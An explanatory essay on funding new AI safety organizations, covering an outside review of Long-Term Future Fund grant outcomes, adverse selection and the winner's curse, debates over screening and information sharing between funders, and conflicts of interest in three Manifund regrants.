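In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, one outsider, Sempere (2021), tried to count the failures too, looking up grant recipients from two LTFF rounds at least two years later and comparing the results with what one could have expected.

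| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, which received about 40% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere found this intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that LTFF was taking about the right amount of risk. Six grants had unknown outcomes, so the success rate could be anywhere from 48%, if all six failed, to 74%, if all six succeeded.

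The count has other weaknesses. Sempere relied mostly on quick online searches, and later learned that some people who seemed to have produced nothing had unpublished or hard-to-find work. Sempere left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. The grants went to many kinds of projects, including a YouTube channel about AI and a community center in Moscow, so the results are weak evidence about new safety organizations in particular. The categories also don't measure the size of a success, which matters most in hits-based giving.

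Sempere observed that people who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do had much better results. A funder making first grants could respond by waiting until applicants have proved themselves through unpaid work, but this would shut out people who can't afford to work for free.

Sempere was surprised that neither LTFF nor a large donor had already done such a review, and no funder seems to have published one since. Manifund's regrants would be fairly easy to review because they are all public. LTFF's grants would be harder, because 52 of the 327 grantees it paid between January 2022 and April 2023 asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

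## What can go wrong when funding untested groups

Most first grants that fail waste a modest amount of money, and a fund that practices hits-based giving expects such losses. More seriously, a small funder can back projects that better-informed funders have quietly turned down, and some projects do damage that far outweighs the cost of the grant.

### Projects that other funders have turned down

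A promising project may lack funding because no other funder has noticed it, or because others found a problem and didn't say so publicly. Projects still looking for money therefore tend to be worse than they look. Economists call this adverse selection.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 applicants are good, and a well-informed funder supports 70% of the good ones and 10% of the others. That leaves the next donor with 6 good applicants and 72 others, so about 8% are good. If the first funder had instead run out of money halfway through the applications, 20% of the remaining applicants would still be good. How much a rejection should count against a project therefore depends on the reason for it, which outsiders rarely know.

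*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch Zhang, 2023) describes some hidden reasons for rejecting applicants, drawn mostly from applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), with details changed to protect the applicants. One academic proposed a line of safety research that seemed new, but a scientist in a neighboring field told Zhang it was common. Another applicant had already received a research grant from LTFF and had produced no results and given no explanation. Zhang looked into rumors about a third applicant and found enough to decline. Zhang's examples of such problems include plagiarism, faked data and harm to colleagues. Other funders or private donors later funded many of the projects Zhang described.

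Donors who move quickly can wrongly assume that a larger funder would support the same project. Several donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that they had funded a project because they were confident LTFF would fund it, and they could do it faster. LTFF had already rejected some of these projects, and the manager doubted that some of the others would have met its bar.

LTFF had reasons to keep its rejections private, since explaining them takes time, can reveal things people said in confidence, and might scare off good applicants. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Zhang wrote that when grantmakers seriously consider a project and reject it, they usually doubt that the applicant is right for the work. A donor who reads only the proposal could easily miss the reasons for that doubt.

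In one of Zhang's examples, however, an applicant's history raised mild concerns. Zhang tried to investigate, but another funder had already made the grant, apparently with less checking. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true. Zhang chose the examples partly because they involved possible harm, so they don't show how common such cases are. LTFF turned down most projects simply because the likely results didn't justify the cost.

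Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, describes a winner's curse in grantmaking in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026). The term comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. If other funders could have supported a project, your grant makes a difference only when all of them decided against it. Their decisions are a reason to think less of the project if they might know something you don't.

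Small funders want to fund projects that would otherwise get nothing, because their money makes the most difference there, but other funders may have had good reasons not to fund those projects. One way to avoid this problem is to fund projects before other funders have considered them. Zhang's warning is about projects that a donor hears of through the usual channels. Someone a regrantor knows personally may not have applied anywhere yet, in which case nobody has rejected them.

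A small funder also can't count on the next funder to catch its mistakes. Stein-Perlman, who evaluated applications for SFF in 2026, wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that evaluators don't normally see what professional grantmakers know about the applicants. He suggested that SFF might not be set up to deal with adverse selection. The organization that runs SFF replied with corrections to several of his other criticisms but didn't address this one.

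### Whether to fund like a seed investor

Austin Chen of Manifund responded to Zhang's examples by saying that he would check with LTFF and others a bit more often, but he doubted that Manifund should put much effort into the problem. He thought AI safety funding was more like seed investing than university admissions. A university wants a high average, so it needs to avoid bad choices, while a seed investor mainly needs to avoid missing the next Facebook, even if that means funding 99 failures. Chen's own startup, Manifold, had "looked pretty sketchy" when it applied for early grants, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator had turned it down.

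Stein-Perlman gives a similar reason for not agonizing over borderline applications. Suppose a funder finds a project that does ten times as much good per dollar as the worst project it would fund, and gets it $1 million. The project produces $10 million of value, while the worst project it would fund would have produced $1 million, so the gain is $9 million. If the funder instead spots that a $1 million project is 1.5 times as good as the worst project it would fund, or blocks one that is half as good, the gain is $500,000, one-eighteenth as much.

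This is a good reason to spend time searching for projects. But the calculation assumes the funder is right that the project is ten times as good, and the winner's curse should make the funder doubt that judgment. The funder should find out why nobody else has funded a project that seems so good, though sometimes the reason is that nobody else has seen it.

Jeff Kaufman, another participant in the 2023 discussion, had a more basic objection to Chen's comparison. A seed investor can lose only the investment, but a bad grant can leave the world worse off than no grant. For example, a funder might pay for public outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or support a researcher with poor judgment about releasing dangerous information.

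Chen agreed that this could happen, but thought its importance depended on how large and how common the harms were. He imagined two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest achieve roughly nothing, so funding everything produces 1000 − 400 = +600. In the second, two projects are worth +1000 each and three are worth −1000 each, so funding everything produces 2000 − 3000 = −1000. Chen thought careful filtering mattered much more in the second set.

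If the successful projects do a total of G good and the bad ones do a total of H harm, funding everything is worth G − H. If screening loses a fraction *a* of the good and removes a fraction *b* of the harm, the result is worth (1 − *a*)G − (1 − *b*)H. Screening is therefore an improvement when the harm it removes, *b*H, is greater than the good it loses, *a*G.

Suppose the screen is clumsy and loses half of the good.

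| Policy | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | +600 | −1000 |
| Screen that removes half the harm | +300 | −500 |
| Screen that removes all the harm | +500 | +1000 |
| Fund nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the first set, screening loses 500 of good and can remove at most 400 of harm, so it makes things worse even if it catches every harmful project. In the second set, screening loses 1000 of good, so it helps if it removes more than a third of the 3000 of harm, but it must remove more than two thirds for the program to be better than funding nothing. These figures leave out the cost of the grants and the screening. Including those costs would make a program that barely breaks even look worse.

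Chen suspected that real projects were more like the first set, because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and the best don't always look promising at the start. This is plausible for most small research grants, but there isn't much evidence either way. Sempere made the only outside attempt to count early LTFF failures, but sorted grants by success and had no category for those that did harm.

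Manifund's way of calculating returns has the same gap. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) estimates that Apollo Research's company raised about $20 million that year, and treats this as a roughly tenfold return on Manifund's early grants. The worst possible result on this measure is zero, and a group that raised a lot of money but harmed the world would count as a success.

The comparison with investing also fails because investors who choose well get more money to invest, while those who choose badly eventually run out. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) argues that a great early donation should do more to increase the donor's influence, as a good investment does. Without such a mechanism, a fund that accepts 99 failures for each success has no automatic way to learn that all 100 of its grants have failed.

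Not every applicant needs a long investigation. Zhang points out that investigating a borderline grant further is useful only if the project could be either very good or very bad and the investigation would reveal which. Most borderline projects are just mediocre. A grant that pays someone to study the inside of a neural network for a few months probably needs little checking for harm, but public advocacy or research that might produce dangerous information deserves much more.

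### Checks between funders

The easiest way to screen an applicant is often to ask someone who has already screened them. In the discussion of Zhang's post, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for sharing this information. Zhang said they were working on one. Caleb Parikh added that LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information somewhat systematically for about a year, though data protection still made sharing hard for most applications.

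Chen said that Manifund had consulted LTFF or Lightspeed on only 2 of its roughly 20 grants so far, mostly because it didn't want to bother them. He favored consulting other funders on grants above about $50,000. For smaller grants, he thought this could take too much of the grantmakers' time and delay the applicant's money. A fund that works in rounds can send other funders a single list of applicants and ask for warnings, but one that accepts applications all year has to ask about each grant separately and wait for the slowest reply.

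A $50,000 threshold would presumably exempt most first grants, since Manifund's average grant in 2025 was about $41,000. The threshold fits Chen's view of the risk better than Kaufman's. A grant's size limits how much money it can waste, but $10,000 may be enough to pay for harmful outreach. It would make more sense to check even small grants when the work could do serious damage, and to skip the check on some larger ones when the only likely failure is an uninteresting paper.

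Some readers disliked the idea of funders privately sharing negative judgments. One commenter, Yellow, argued that a judgment too sensitive or subjective to publish usually shouldn't circulate in private either. Yellow thought funders should expose faked data publicly and judge proposals for themselves, and that someone who failed to deliver on a small grant should be free to try again elsewhere. Another commenter, weeatquince, was uncomfortable with grantmakers telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant.

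Zhang partly agreed. Zhang thought a funder shouldn't tell other funders that a proposal missed its bar, or pass on criticism of published work they can read for themselves. It should share what they can't easily find out, such as the quality of unpublished results, its conclusions about someone's character, or an expert's opinion from an unfamiliar field. This seems about right, but it doesn't help an applicant who has been wrongly accused and never hears about it. LTFF generally didn't give rejected applicants detailed reasons, mainly because it had more urgent uses for its time. Chen suggested a channel that anyone could read but only grantmakers could write in.

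Sharing opinions can also make funders less independent. Suppose ten funders separately consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly funding it. The chance that at least one funds it is about 65%. One overoptimistic funder is enough for the project to get money, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. But a brilliant, strange project that each funder has only a 10% chance of appreciating also has about a 65% chance of being funded. If all ten follow one funder's opinion, the chance falls to 10% in both cases.

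Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that new AI money will go to cautious, bureaucratic organizations that fear adverse selection and all make the same mistakes. Lightcone Commons is meant to let funders share information without having to agree. Evaluators can show their assessments to every funder on the platform or limit sensitive ones to a few people, and nobody has a veto. This addresses the arithmetic fairly well, because a funder can read a warning and still disagree with it. It doesn't answer weeatquince's objection, because even the most open setting hides assessments from applicants.

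### Three regrants that Manifund questioned

Manifund has published doubts about some of its own grants, which few funders do. Richardson discussed three grants that weren't a good fit for regranting. Chen added that other funders could have made these grants just as well, but that Manifund wasn't calling them bad.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's $200,000 regrant to Epoch AI paid for a trial version of a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. The public description was only a few lines long. When Chen approved the grant, he wrote on its Manifund page, *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, that Manifund would prefer more detail, but that Epoch reasonably didn't want anyone to copy the idea first. He also noted that Manifund gives its regrantors "considerable deference". Yet Manifund's stated policy was to publish all grants and to recommend other funders, such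 as LTFF or SFF, for any unsuited to publication.

Richardson's more serious concern was that the benchmark might speed up AI development. AI companies train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, so a hard test with reliable scoring can help train them. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had exclusive access to most of it. Aschenbrenner's case for the grant was that credible tests help forecast AI progress and give policymakers better information. The benchmark could have both effects, and because the details were confidential, outsiders had little basis for judging which was larger.

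Epoch already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, but not for this project. Aschenbrenner listed this among his reservations about the grant, though he added that benchmarks are especially expensive to build. Richardson wondered whether it meant that Epoch's leaders and usual funders thought the project less valuable than Epoch's other work, which would be another example of the winner's curse.

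In the second regrant, Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a project of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit he directs. The money helped launch AI Frontiers, a site for articles about AI. Under conflicts of interest, Hendrycks wrote, "I will be advising this project." The proposal on the same page, Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, listed him as part of the team, and he became the site's editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the site, but argued that donors who admire Hendrycks's organization can give to it directly, and that they give him a regranting budget to find other people's projects.

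Hendrycks disputed the criticism. AI Frontiers had been public for only two weeks, and he thought an earlier grant of his would be a fairer example because it was similar and had had more time to show results. That $190,000 grant funded a test of whether AI models have knowledge useful for making weapons. Manifund now lists it among its greatest successes and describes the test as the standard one for research on removing hazardous knowledge from models. So a regrantor with a close connection to a project can still choose well. But Hendrycks didn't address Richardson's point about what the budget was for in his reply.

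Adam Gleave gave the third regrant, $100,000, to SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management and rates AI companies on it. Richardson worried that it was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could manage. Gleave had raised the same concern on the grant's Manifund page. He noted that SaferAI was working on standards, ratings and policy advice at once, but planned to narrow its focus over the next six months. He still gave it about a quarter of his regranting budget.

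Gleave defended the grant by saying that SaferAI was one of very few AI policy groups to have had any influence in the European Union, and the only one he could think of in France. It also couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy or many other sources. That makes the grant look better than Richardson suggested. SaferAI had other funders, but an organization that can't take money from the largest one is a sensible place for a small funder to make a difference.

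Of the three grants, only Epoch's raises a serious question of harm. The main risk was that AI Frontiers might have found the money anyway, and that SaferAI might not have used it well. Those are reasons to prefer another grant, but a check for dangerous projects wouldn't have caught them. A regrantor can guard against both risks by asking who else would fund the group and what it would do differently with the money. The regrantor also needs to check separately for harm, because funding a project that nobody else would fund can cause a lot of harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

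### Personal knowledge and conflicts of interest

Evan Hubinger was well placed to judge Jesse Hoogland because he had been Hoogland's mentor. But mentors also tend to want their students to succeed, and a student's success makes them look good. Nothing suggests that this influenced Hubinger's decision about Timaeus, but a donor who relies on Hubinger's private knowledge can't easily tell whether his judgment reflects that knowledge or loyalty.

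Excluding everyone with a connection to an applicant would also remove much of the knowledge about them. At LTFF, Zhang at first stepped aside over even small conflicts of interest, but later decided that this led to worse decisions and made colleagues spend time learning what Zhang already knew. Zhang's later rule was that grantmakers should always step aside for romantic partners, nearly always for people they work or live with, and probably for close friends. For other relationships, they should usually disclose the connection and still take part. Zhang also tried to avoid becoming too friendly with grantees.

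Under this rule, Hubinger would probably have needed only to disclose the mentoring, while Hendrycks would very likely have had to step aside. But stepping aside works best on a committee, where colleagues can make the decision instead. A regrantor decides alone, so they would have to give up the grant or persuade another regrantor to make it. Richardson thought grants to a regrantor's own projects deserved extra skepticism, but didn't want to ban them. Asking a second regrantor to agree, at least for large grants to a regrantor's own organization, would be a modest burden.

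Committee members can have conflicts of interest too. Parikh and Habryka helped manage LTFF and were evaluators on Lightcone Commons when LTFF sent money through it. The reader who commented on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people making the decisions, and thought this was inevitable and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it. Manifund makes that easier by requiring regrantors to state their connections on a public page. Richardson could criticize Hendrycks's grant because Hendrycks's disclosure was public.
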